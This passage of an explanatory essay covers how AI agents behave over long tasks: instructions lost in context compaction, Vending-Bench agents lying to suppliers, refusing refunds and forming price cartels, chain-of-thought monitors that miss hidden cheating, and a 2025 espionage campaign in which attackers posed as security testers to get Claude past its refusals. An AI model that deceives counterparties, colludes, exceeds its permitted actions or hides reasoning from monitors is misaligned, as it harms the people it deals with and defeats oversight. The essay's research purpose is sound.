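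The chat results are the least realistic because each history joins about 128 separate conversations, so a model has some reason to treat an instruction from the first one as out of date.

Retention fell as the history grew longer. It reached about 90% with 10,000 tokens of tool use, but with 100,000 tokens the best open-model method kept 36%. That method's summaries were almost the same length in both cases, 533 tokens and 631, so ten times as much material had to fit into about the same space. Constraints given earlier were also lost more often. At 100,000 tokens, the method kept 36% of constraints from the start of the history, 57% from the middle and 80% from the end. When a user gives an instruction once and then lets the agent read a huge inbox, the instruction sits at the start of a long history, where retention was lowest.

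Compacting earlier would shorten each history but require more summaries. Stronger wording helped somewhat. Calling the instruction an important constraint raised retention from 24% to 38% for gpt-oss-120b with OpenClaw's prompt.

The team also tested how losing a constraint affects behavior, using six of the constraints and letting gpt-oss-120b answer freely or call tools. The model acted as the constraint required 28% of the time without being given it, and 73% of the time when it was in the full history. After compaction the figure was 32%, so the instruction had lost nearly all its effect. When the researchers added the constraint after the summary, compliance rose to almost 100%. A long history also weakens an instruction without compaction, since compliance with the full history was only 73%.

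For the separate store in the last row of the table, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each message from the user and adds any lasting instruction to a list outside the conversation. The harness attaches this list to every new summary. This requires no retraining, but it can't guarantee that the agent will obey, as the 13 deletions after a reminder show. A harness that requires a person to approve each deletion doesn't depend on the model retaining the instruction.

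Wang and colleagues did not test any frontier models as summarizers. They used gpt-oss-120b, GPT-5.4-mini, Qwen3-30B-A3B and the very small Gemma 4 E4B. GPT-5.4-mini's 98% in one setting suggests that a better model with a suitable prompt can avoid most of the loss, so the 17% is a bad guide to leading agents. But Salle and colleagues also found rules missing from summaries by two stronger models, GPT-5.4 and, much less often, Claude Opus 4.6. Neither study covers GPT-6 or the Claude Fable models.

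### When the lost rule is a company's policy

In *Governance Decay* (June 2026), Shiyang Chen of the Beijing Institute of Technology measured how often agents break a rule after compaction may have removed it. The paper gives the example of an assistant that is not allowed to email anyone outside the company. It refuses a request to send a contract to an outside lawyer. After more work and a compaction, it gets the same request and sends the contract.

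Chen tested nine such rules on seven models, running each combination three times, and used a program to check the agent's tool call for the forbidden action. No agent broke the rule while it was in the context. After one compaction, agents broke it in 30% of runs. Agents given no rule took the forbidden action in 47% of runs, so compaction removed much of the rule's effect but not all of it.

After compaction, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.5 broke the rules in 59% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 19%, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 4% and GLM-5.1 in none. But in a further test on five of the rules, GLM-5.1 broke them 7% of the time when it worked from its own summaries and 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. The model that writes the summary therefore matters at least as much as the model that acts on it.

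Agents never broke a rule that stayed in the summary, but they broke missing rules 38% of the time, almost the same as the 37% in the inbox experiment. Unlike Wang and colleagues, Chen found that restoring the rule after compaction eliminated violations in the main tests. One likely reason for the difference is that Chen's agents faced a single request, while the inbox agents worked through many steps and had many chances to delete something.

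Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for ordinary company policies, such as a spending limit, but by only six points for safety norms that models often follow without being told. No agent disclosed a customer's social security number after compaction. Training puts such norms in the model's weights, which compaction doesn't change, but one company's policy or one user's request usually exists only in the context or in a file.

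Chen's tests forced unusually short summaries, so the percentages don't estimate how often deployed agents fail. Cutting the summary limit from 300 words to 15 reduced the share of rules that survived from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%.

### Could such a forgetful agent do anything worse?

Yue's agent did its damage with very little planning. It searched the inbox, moved what it found to the trash and searched again. If her explanation is right, a limit on memory caused the harm. An agent with room for the whole inbox would probably have kept waiting, as hers did with the toy inbox. A law that restricted agents' memory to make them safer would make accidents like this more likely.

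Losing some email is not serious harm, so the incident does not refute the claim that serious harm requires long planning. But the agent's limited access limited the damage, and the same short loop could do far more harm with access to a company's only backups. One of Chen's rules forbade deleting data from a live company database, and compaction raised the violation rate for that rule by 14 percentage points.

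Someone who thinks danger requires long planning might reply that an agent this forgetful couldn't do anything worse. On this view, a large harmful project involves many facts and intermediate results, and an agent that loses one sentence from its user would surely lose those too.

The evidence suggests that agents forget selectively. Yue's agent had apparently lost the instruction to wait, yet it was still working with a cutoff date and a list of messages to keep. The coding agents that Salle and colleagues tested often scored just as well after losing their rules. An agent can therefore forget its limits and still do its task competently. Some of the worst actions, such as wiping a disk, take only one command.

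The reply is stronger for a plan that the agent would have to hide. Compaction can erase whatever the model has not written down, and if the model writes the plan in a file, a person may find it. Forgetfulness is a real obstacle to a long secret scheme, but much less of one when the person running the agent wants the harm, because the agent can then keep its plan in ordinary files, as the agents that wrote the C compiler did with their progress notes.

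## A simulated year of running a shop: Vending-Bench

Vending-Bench is a test in which an agent runs a vending-machine business for months of simulated time. Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI systems behave when they work without supervision, released it in February 2025. Ordering drinks, filling the machine, setting prices and collecting the cash are each easy, but doing them sensibly through thousands of messages is hard, so the test measures the ability to keep pursuing a goal more than skill at making plans. Backlund and Petersson (2025) point out that it also measures the ability to acquire money, which an AI would need in many hypothetical disasters.

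### How the business works

The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It finds wholesalers with a search engine and emails them about products. OpenAI's GPT-4o writes the replies, using real information about each company. The goods the agent orders reach its storage room a few days later. A second agent, which stands in for a person or a robot, stocks the vending machine, sets the prices and collects the cash when the first agent requests it. Each action advances the clock by five minutes to five hours, and a separate tool skips to the next morning.

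Every product has a reference price, a base level of sales and a price elasticity, which determines how strongly sales respond to price. With an elasticity of −2, for example, a price 10% above the reference cuts sales by about 20%. The simulation also adjusts sales for the weekday, the month, the weather and the variety on offer, then adds random noise. An agent that keeps good records can discover some of these patterns. The most successful agent noticed that it sold more at weekends.

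In the standard version, the model receives only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history. To keep anything older, it can write in a scratchpad, save text under a label, or use a database searchable by meaning. A run lasts 2,000 messages, but ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth, which is the sum of its cash, the money still in the machine, and unsold stock at the wholesale price.

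### The breakdowns of 2025

Each model had five runs, most of which used about 25 million tokens. The human baseline came from one person who had never seen the task before and spent five hours on it.

| Player | Average net worth | Worst run | Average units sold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 |
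| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged more than twice the person's result, but it increased its net worth in only three of its five runs. All the models had runs that failed, usually after the same small mistake. On the morning of the expected delivery date in a supplier's email, the agent assumed the goods had arrived and asked the second agent to stock the machine. Sometimes the goods did not arrive until later that day, so the second agent reported an error. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but the models took the error as a sign of something much worse.

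In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent also misremembered the rules, believing that ten days without sales would end the business. It announced that it was closing, then noticed that the $2 fee was still leaving its account and wrote to the FBI to report an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime". When the harness prompted it to continue, it replied that the business was dead and that no mission could continue, although it still had most of its money.

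Other models broke down differently. In its worst run, o3-mini wrote for about 1,300 messages that it would advance to the next day, without calling the tool to do so. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and sent daily threats, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. The goods had arrived after Haiku's only check. Models rarely recovered, but Gemini 2.0 Flash did after giving up early. Hundreds of messages later, it noticed the date on an old email, worked out that the delivery had come after its attempt to restock, and made some sales.

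These agents misunderstood their current situation and kept acting on that misunderstanding, a failure Luo and colleagues later called belief trapping. A better initial plan would not have helped much, since the plan was only ever to buy stock and sell it.

### Was the context window to blame?

Backlund and Petersson tested whether full context windows caused the breakdowns. For each of nine models, they compared the average day the 30,000-token window filled with the average day sales stopped. Sonnet's window filled on day 51 and its sales stopped on day 102. Haiku stopped selling on day 8, although its window would typically have filled around day 32. Across the nine models, the correlation between the two days was 0.167, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Backlund and Petersson took this as evidence that the breakdowns do not stem from memory limits.

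Because the input stops growing once the window is full, the check shows only that growing length can't explain a collapse 51 days later. The agent could still forget something important at any time after the window fills, since it loses its oldest messages whenever it adds new ones. The transcripts are better evidence against forgetting, because the usual mistake concerned a delivery ordered a few days earlier. If Sonnet's window took 51 days to fill, the email about that delivery was probably still in it.

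More memory did not help GPT-4o mini, the only model on which Vending-Bench tested it. It was tested with windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and did worse with the larger ones. It used its notes about equally often at each size. This is weak evidence that memory does harm, because there were only five runs per setting and the results were very uneven. A larger window may have hurt because it keeps more of the agent's own confused messages. In the running-sum test, a history full of errors led to more errors. Models also did not always consult their notes. Sonnet wrote a long summary in its scratchpad every day and never read one back, though writing it may have helped the model think.

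### The second version

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* simulates a full year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Conditions are harsher than in the first version. Suppliers may quote absurd prices or change the terms after a deal, deliveries run late, reliable wholesalers go out of business, and customers demand refunds. But the agent has better tools for notes and reminders. The score counts only the money in the bank at the end of the year, so it isn't comparable with the 2025 scores.

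In February 2026, the business magazine Inc. reported averages of about $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $5,478 for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-6 Astra raised the record to $15,515 by September. By mid-November, Gemini 4 Carbon led with $16,484, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). Andon Labs once estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000, almost four times as much.

The clearest improvement is in consistency. In 2025, all the models used their tools much less after about day 120. The best models now use them at a steady rate all year. They also buy well, either by bargaining persistently or by finding better suppliers. Andon Labs considers steady tool use and good buying the two traits that the leaders tend to share.

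A low score therefore needn't mean that an agent lost track of what it was doing. Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth in November with $9,628. According to 新智元, the model placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts, and it bargained weakly and paid 40% more for the same goods. It also had trouble keeping track of things. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces a similar test with many machines, objects that it is hard to tell from final outcomes alone why agents succeed or fail. Fable 5.2's balance, for example, doesn't show how much the model lost through poor memory and how much through caution.

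It is also unclear how far skill in the simulation carries over to real trade. In December 2026, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* began letting AI models start real businesses that they devise themselves. Fifteen of the businesses on its page had made 12 sales in total, and each had lost between $18 and $503. These figures are very early, and new businesses often lose money at first. But a real shop has to attract its customers, whom Vending-Bench generates by formula.

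### What stronger agents did to win

As agents became better at staying on task, Andon Labs began to find misconduct in the transcripts. Because models often misremember prices, Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the figure up on purpose.

One clear case comes from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). On day 200 of one run, Claude Opus 5.5 needed a new supplier. It cut the prices it had agreed with its last supplier by about 21% and told the new one that it had been paying roughly those amounts for months, though it had used the old supplier for about three weeks. In another run, its current supplier refused it a discount, and it then told a competitor that it was already paying the discounted price. The competitor matched that price.

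Opus 4.6 also offered a customer a $3.50 refund and then decided not to pay it. Grok 4.7 refused most refunds and wrote a policy in its notes to hide duplicate shipments from suppliers. A note like this can keep a dishonest practice going for the rest of the run.

In the Arena, a version of the test in which several agents run machines at the same location, models could also email one another. Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, describes a July contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell them for less than $2.15. After the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, and Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus then matched the lower price, and Sol complained to the management and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus. According to *AI Model Cheats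 Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*, Opus later broke 11 agreements, far more than the other models.

The table, which draws mainly on Andon Labs' September results, shows no tendency for the best-performing agents to be the most dishonest. That tendency should appear if staying on course for a year made agents dishonest.

| Model | Average balance after a year | Conduct that Andon Labs reported |
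| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about 30 times |
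| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices to suppliers |

Within the Claude family there is some sign of a trade-off between good conduct and profit. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still joined some price cartels but seemed to have dropped the deceptive and power-seeking behavior of earlier models, and that it made less money. The misconduct returned in the next model tested, Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes the model planning to supply a rival's stock to lock the rival into "a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". But GPT-6 Astra made more money than any Claude model without lying, so deception isn't necessary for a high score. All these agents could pursue one goal for a simulated year, but their conduct differed, probably because developers had trained them differently.

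### What the instructions rewarded

The instructions tell the agent that its primary goal is to maximize profits and its bank balance, and that it will be judged only on the balance. Manthorpe (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes a stronger phrase, "whatever it takes". In the July contest, the managers answered every message by saying that they might or might not act on it, and never intervened. An agent could reasonably have concluded that the rules allowed bluffing, as poker does.

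Some of the models also appear to have known that they were in a simulation. Manthorpe reports that Opus 4.6 worked this out, and the models in the July contest reportedly knew it too. Fable 5.2 recalled details of the original paper, including the elasticity, reference price and base sales assigned to each product. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a setup and assumed customer complaints were test questions.

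This makes the misconduct weaker evidence of how agents would treat real suppliers, but they wouldn't necessarily treat them better, because knowing about a test can also improve behavior. In a tentative experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at a task designed to tempt it. When the prompt stated that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior, it cheated in 7%. The same sentence barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. A model that recognizes Vending-Bench might lie more because the suppliers are fictional, or less because its behavior is being measured, and the final balance can't show which.

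### Whether a long run changes the goal

The agents of 2025 mostly failed because they misread their situation. Over a long run, an agent might also move away from the goal in its instructions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) call this tendency goal drift in *Technical Report*. They studied it in models already in use, so training played no part in the change.

They looked at two ways an agent might drift from its goal. In the first, the agent faces pressure to adopt a competing goal. A shop agent told to sell only healthy snacks might get repeated messages urging it to stock sweets. In the second, the agent has to pursue another goal for a while as a means to its own. It might spend a month raising money to buy a refrigerator for fresh fruit, then keep raising money after it has enough. They measured drift by comparing the agent's choices with a neutral baseline.

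All the agents tested tended to drift more when a long task required them to adapt and when something pushed them toward another goal, but some kept to their goals much better than others. Further experiments linked drift to pattern-matching, as the models became more likely to continue earlier behavior as their context grew. An agent that has spent a month raising money, for instance, has a context full of examples of doing so. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) builds on the same code and again finds that pressure from the context can undermine an agent's goal.

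A profitable year in Vending-Bench is poor evidence against goal drift. The agent is told to make money and spends nearly all its time trying to, so it would behave much the same whether it was following its instructions or its habits. A better test would require the agent to stop earning halfway through and spend the money on something else. That case also matters for safety, because some researchers argue that an agent with almost any goal has reason to gather money and power as a means to it.

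The goal-drift experiments also have limits. They tested agents from early 2025 or before, and Vending-Bench shows how much agents have improved since then at sustaining a long task. The experiments also put the agents under pressure deliberately, and an ordinary job may involve much less of it.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

An agent that drifts toward another goal fails in a consistent direction, whereas the agent that wrote to the FBI did something that served no goal at all. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) split errors into two parts to find out which kind of failure to expect from very capable models.

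Suppose the best price for a drink is x* and an agent sets the price x, which varies when the same task is run again. Its average squared error is then

E[(x − x*)<sup>2</sup>] = (E[x] − x*)<sup>2</sup> + Var(x).

The first term on the right is the squared bias, which shows how far the agent's average price is from the best one. The second is the variance, which shows how much its prices differ between runs. What Hägele and colleagues call error-incoherence is the variance's share of the total. If the best price is $2.00, three agents might compare like this:

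| Prices in repeated runs | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always $2.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| $1.50 or $2.50, equally often | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| $2.00 or $3.00, equally often | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The first agent behaves as if it were aiming at the wrong price. The second aims correctly on average but is unreliable.

In all the tasks and frontier models Hägele and colleagues measured, failures became more incoherent the longer the models spent reasoning and acting. The effect of model size varied between experiments, so they think larger models alone are unlikely to remove the problem. On this evidence, an agent that fails late in a long task is more likely to do something erratic than to consistently pursue a wrong goal.

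The 2025 shop results fit this well, since the same model with the same instructions could earn thousands of dollars in one run and sell nothing in the next. The 2026 results fit less well, because GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515 with a margin of only $1,074 either way, after a year of cheating suppliers and late deliveries. These results don't strictly contradict Hägele and colleagues, who compared shorter and longer efforts, while the leaderboard compares older and newer models on a task of fixed length. But the leaderboard does show that a model can complete a very long run without becoming incoherent.

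Error-incoherence is also a share of the total error, so it can rise while a model improves. If the squared bias falls from 0.25 to 0.01 and the variance from 0.25 to 0.04, error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.8, although the total error falls to a tenth of what it was. The model is safer on both counts. Danger depends on how much consistent error remains, which can't be determined from the share alone.

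The split also depends on what counts as an error. A lie that gets a lower price from a supplier is a success if the target is the bank balance. If the target includes honest dealing, Opus 5's price cartels are a consistent error, made in all six of its Arena games by an agent that otherwise did its job well.

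## How far a model can plan without writing anything down

Andon Labs could tell that some of its shop agents lied on purpose because it could read their written reasoning. This kind of supervision works only if the reasoning that matters is in the text. People can read a long plan before the agent carries it out if the model has to use the text as working memory to make the plan, but not if the model can make it without writing it down.

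### Looking ahead to a rhyme

In 2025, Anthropic researchers studied whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, plans silently when it writes rhyming couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have looked for a rhyme only when it reached the last word, or chosen "rabbit" first and written the line to end with it.

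To find out which, the researchers trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's layers in a form that is easier to interpret. The transcoder breaks the model's computation into features, many of which become active for one recognizable word or idea. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second.

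To test whether those features affected what came next, the researchers changed them. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they replaced it with "green", the line ended in "green", although that doesn't rhyme. The earlier words of the line also changed to lead naturally to the new ending, so the model was planning ahead when it wrote them.

The plan also covered only seven words, and the first line had already narrowed the ending to a few rhymes.

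The Anthropic study was qualitative, and other researchers have since tried simpler methods on more models. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) found that adding a signal to a model's internal state could change the coming rhyme in many models, and could also change the answer to a question. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui studied three families of open models. In all three, a simple classifier could read the coming rhyme from the model's internal state at the line break, more easily in larger models. But when they swapped that state for another, they found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on it. A model can therefore contain information about a later word without using it to choose earlier ones.

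### Maths problems with the reasoning switched off

Researchers can test how much a model can work out silently by giving it problems and making it answer immediately. Greenblatt, of the safety research organization Redwood Research, did this with fairly easy competition maths in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*. ("CoT" is chain of thought, another name for written reasoning, and a forward pass is one run through the model's layers.) Greenblatt then used METR's method to express the results as human working time.

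Without writing anything down, Claude Opus 4.5 had an even chance of solving problems that take a person about 3.5 minutes. The length of problems that models could solve with this success rate had been doubling roughly every nine months. Opus 4.5 itself estimated the human times, so the trend is more reliable than the 3.5-minute figure.

A related experiment by Greenblatt, *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, gave models meaningless text, such as a row of numbers, before they had to answer. Opus 4.5 solved 45% of the problems without the filler and 51% with it. Earlier studies found no such benefit in models released before 2024. The filler contains no reasoning, but it gives the model more positions at which to compute.

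GPT-6 Astra did far better than the trend predicted. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute put Astra's silent horizon on competition maths at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Greenblatt's rate of growth, a model released in September 2026 should have reached about seven minutes. The institute warns that the 30.9-minute figure may be too high because Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

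A second estimate, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, used 37 sets of tasks that also covered science, programming and puzzles. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, so those ten were too easy to show its limit. Fitting a curve to the 31 sets with very short answers gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, with no useful upper bound. The researchers then added ten imaginary sets of tasks lasting two to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them, which lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, with an interval from eight minutes to an hour. Their guess is 15 to 40 minutes, compared with about three minutes for GPT-5.5.

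One commenter objected that nobody knows whether Astra would fail every such task, and that the data support only a horizon "somewhere north of 8 minutes". The objection is fair, since the assumed failures account for most of the difference between 2.5 hours and 19 minutes.

The results for separate kinds of task are more useful for judging planning.

| Task, without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Astra's 50% horizon (95% interval) |
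| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competition maths | 39% | 77% | 17 to 41 minutes |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% | 50 seconds to 2.1 minutes |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% | 1.3 to 1.7 minutes |
| Tower of London | 37% | 70% | 14 to 23 seconds |
| KenKen (number puzzles) | 3% | 15% | 7 to 25 seconds |

The Tower of London is a puzzle, related to the Tower of Hanoi, that psychologists use to test planning. The player moves balls between pegs to reach a target arrangement. Of the tasks in the table, it is the closest to pure planning, and Astra's silent horizon on it is under half a minute. The 30-minute figure for maths is therefore a poor guide to how long a plan the model can make silently. One likely reason for the gap is that knowing the right theorem can replace many steps of a maths problem, whereas solving the puzzle requires tracking the position after each move.

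### What writing adds

The same models can do far longer tasks when they can write things down. METR put the time horizon of Opus 4.5 at 5.3 hours, about 90 times its silent horizon in maths. Astra can reportedly do tasks as long as a work week, or about 40 hours, which is nearly 80 times the institute's figure of 30.9 minutes for its silent horizon.

These ratios exaggerate the benefit of written reasoning, because METR's agents work on different tasks and can also use tools and files. The running-sum test is a cleaner comparison because the task stayed the same. In that test too, models could handle far more at once when they wrote out their reasoning.

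Both abilities have grown at similar rates. METR first reported a doubling time of seven months, and Greenblatt's figure for the silent horizon is nine months. If Astra's maths score is not inflated, the silent horizon has recently been growing faster too.

### Why hard tasks force reasoning into text

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) is a position paper by about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere. Its case for reading models' reasoning starts from how language models compute. A standard model processes each token through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can use results only from the layers below it, so a result from the top can return to the bottom only as a token that the model writes and then reads.

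A model with L layers that writes nothing can carry out a chain of at most about L steps in which each step depends on the one before. If it writes T tokens of reasoning, the chain can be about L × T steps long. With 100 layers and 1,000 tokens, that is about 100,000 steps rather than 100. If a task needs a longer chain than the layers allow, the model has to write down intermediate results, which a person or another program can read.

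Filler text lets the model do more work in parallel, but it doesn't remove this limit, because the model can't store a result in the filler and build on it later.

The limit applies to the number of steps rather than the time a person would need. A model that gets more done in each step, or already knows a shortcut, can solve a problem that takes a person half an hour without writing anything down. The argument therefore doesn't set a fixed length beyond which a plan must appear in the text, and Astra's maths results suggest that the length a model can manage silently is growing quickly in some subjects.

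Korbak and colleagues also give a weaker reason for optimism, that models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. Training can change this habit without changing the number of layers. Their paper asked developers to test how well people can monitor a model through its reasoning and to publish the results, as TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) recounts.

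### What the text can leave out

A model may write reasoning that has little to do with its answer. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tested this by cutting the reasoning off at successive points and having the model finish from there. They looked for passages that changed the probability of the final answer by more than ten percentage points. Only 42% of GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning texts on a set of difficult science questions contained such a passage. The figure was 15% for a smaller version of the model on ethical judgments. In texts without such a passage, many small influences could still add up to a large one, but in many of these cases the model had probably nearly settled its answer before it wrote anything.

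Astra's system card describes a set of health questions in which a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers. In its reasoning, Astra left out the change and gave a justification that seemed independent of it. Someone who read only the reasoning would have had trouble telling that the change had influenced the answers.

OpenAI also found that Astra generally writes less than GPT-5.6 Sol and more often leaves out information that a monitor needs. Most of the difference in omissions disappeared when the two models' reasoning was equally long. The UK AI Security Institute could generally follow Astra's reasoning, although the reasoning is more compressed than that of earlier models and more of its phrases are unclear.

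Incomplete reasoning can still be valuable evidence. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and answers. But a supervisor learns much more from finding a harmful plan in the text than from finding none.

### Training can hide reasoning or bring it back

Long reasoning is expensive, so developers have a motive to shorten it. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B to answer science questions with less text. Another model rated how complete and understandable GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning was on a scale from 0 to 4, and the average fell from 3.79 to 3.48.

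They then tried to reverse such losses with a reward based on

I(O; Z | X),

the conditional mutual information between the output O and the written reasoning Z, given the prompt X. This measures how much the reasoning reveals about the output to someone who has already seen the prompt. In practice, they had the model answer each prompt several times. They compared the probability of each output after its own reasoning with its average probability over all the reasoning texts for that prompt. If these are 0.8 and 0.2, the reward is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, before an adjustment for length. An output that is equally likely whatever the reasoning earns nothing.

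This recovered 56% of the loss while keeping 80% of the saving in length. The team also tried it on a small programming model that cheated in 86% of attempts and rarely mentioned this in its reasoning. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught 1.4% of the cheating. After the new training, the model cheated in 27% of attempts and the monitor caught 37% of the cheating. Rewarding longer reasoning instead raised detection to only 3.9%, so the improvement did not come from having more text to read alone.

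The monitor still missed most of the remaining cheating, and Anwar and colleagues have not yet extended the method to agents that work over many steps. But the results show that developers have some control over how informative the reasoning is.

Developers can also damage a model's written reasoning by accident. OpenAI disclosed that it had unintentionally graded some models' reasoning during training. It tries to avoid this because a model may learn to write whatever earns a high grade. OpenAI found no clear harm in these cases, but expects that enough grading of this kind would make the reasoning less useful for monitoring.

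### Designs that reason outside the text

The argument from layers assumes that results return to the model's first layer only as text. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, warn that developers could adopt latent reasoning, in which a model carries its intermediate results forward as internal numbers. It could then reason for a long time without producing anything people can read. Other kinds of network can already plan internally. Anwar and colleagues cite one that learned the box-pushing game Sokoban and built up and refined a plan without using any words.

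In September 2026, The Information reported that Astra uses a limited form of this idea called recurrent depth, which runs the same text through part of the model more than once. If a model with L layers ran all of them R times for each token, it could take about L × R dependent steps before writing anything. Several safety researchers were alarmed, according to *Astra is hard to monitor*. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the 2025 position paper, replied that the depth of computation in Astra is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Some critics then softened their view.

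Depth would at most double, which is a small change compared with the thousands of tokens that reasoning models write, but the cause of Astra's silent ability is still disputed. OpenAI attributes it mainly to a more capable model. *Astra is hard to monitor* counters that general progress alone would be expected to give a silent maths horizon of five to nine minutes, so something else probably contributed. OpenAI's explanation would worry supervisors more, because developers can choose not to use recurrent depth but are unlikely to stop making models more capable.

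### Long plans made of short ones

An agent that works for days does not have to fit its whole plan into a single computation without writing anything down. A detailed plan that depends on remembering earlier results would normally leave traces in the agent's files or summaries.

An agent might not need to remember a simpler plan, because the same model in a similar situation can work out the next step again. One commenter on the Astra estimate argued that a few minutes' worth of silent thought is enough to form an intention, and that an agent can repeat that thinking any number of times during a long task. But another thought that even 15 to 60 minutes would be too short for ambitious long-term planning, provided that AI companies supervise their models competently.

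In the million-move Tower of Hanoi run, short steps added up to a very long course of action, but people had supplied the strategy in writing. The rhyme studies and maths tests don't show whether a model can keep to its own unwritten strategy over thousands of separate steps, because each measures only a single line or answer.

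## Attacks of many steps: a spying campaign, a test network and accidental break-ins

Breaking into a company's network usually takes dozens of steps over hours or days. The attacker must find a way in, work out how the machines connect, obtain passwords and reach the valuable data, while keeping track of what has already worked. If long planning matters for any harm that agents can do today, it should matter here. The evidence comes from an espionage campaign in 2025, a simulated company network, and several accidental break-ins during model tests in 2026. In all of them a language model carried out most of the work, but the plan and the memory often came from outside the model.

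### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group was using Claude Code to break into organizations' systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

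The operators began each attack by entering a target. Software they had built around Claude then gave small technical jobs to separate Claude agents. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with attacks, so the operators pretended to work for security firms testing defenses. Each job also looked legitimate on its own.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, at times performing several operations per second. People did the rest, which included choosing the targets, approving the move from scouting to breaking in and the use of stolen credentials, and deciding what data to take. In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes. People accounted for about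 3% to 5% of the working time in these examples, but they still controlled whether the attack went ahead.

Much of the memory was also kept outside the model. The operators' software tracked how far each attack had got, determined when to start the next phase and combined the results of many sessions. Claude also wrote files listing the services it had found, the credentials and data it had taken, and its progress. Like a coding agent's progress files, these let an attack resume after an interruption and let one operator take over from another.

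It is less clear who planned the work between approvals. Anthropic describes Claude breaking the attack into tasks, which would be planning. But it also describes the surrounding software managing the phases while Claude carried out specific actions on the operators' instructions. The agents that did the individual tasks can't have planned the campaign, because the operators hid its wider purpose from them.

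Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Without those checks, Claude could base every later step on a false result, much as the shop agents of 2025 based their actions on a mistaken belief that a delivery had arrived.

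Some security specialists doubted Anthropic's account, according to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic AI espionage disclosure*, which summarizes an analysis by the consultancy Thoughtworks. The published report contains none of the technical traces, such as network addresses or file fingerprints, that other defenders could use to check it. Anthropic says it shared information with the authorities, industry partners and affected organizations, so the evidence may exist in private. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since the report recommends AI for cyber defense. The figure of 80% to 90% is especially uncertain, because Anthropic inferred it from the speed, volume and pattern of requests and could see only the group's use of Claude.

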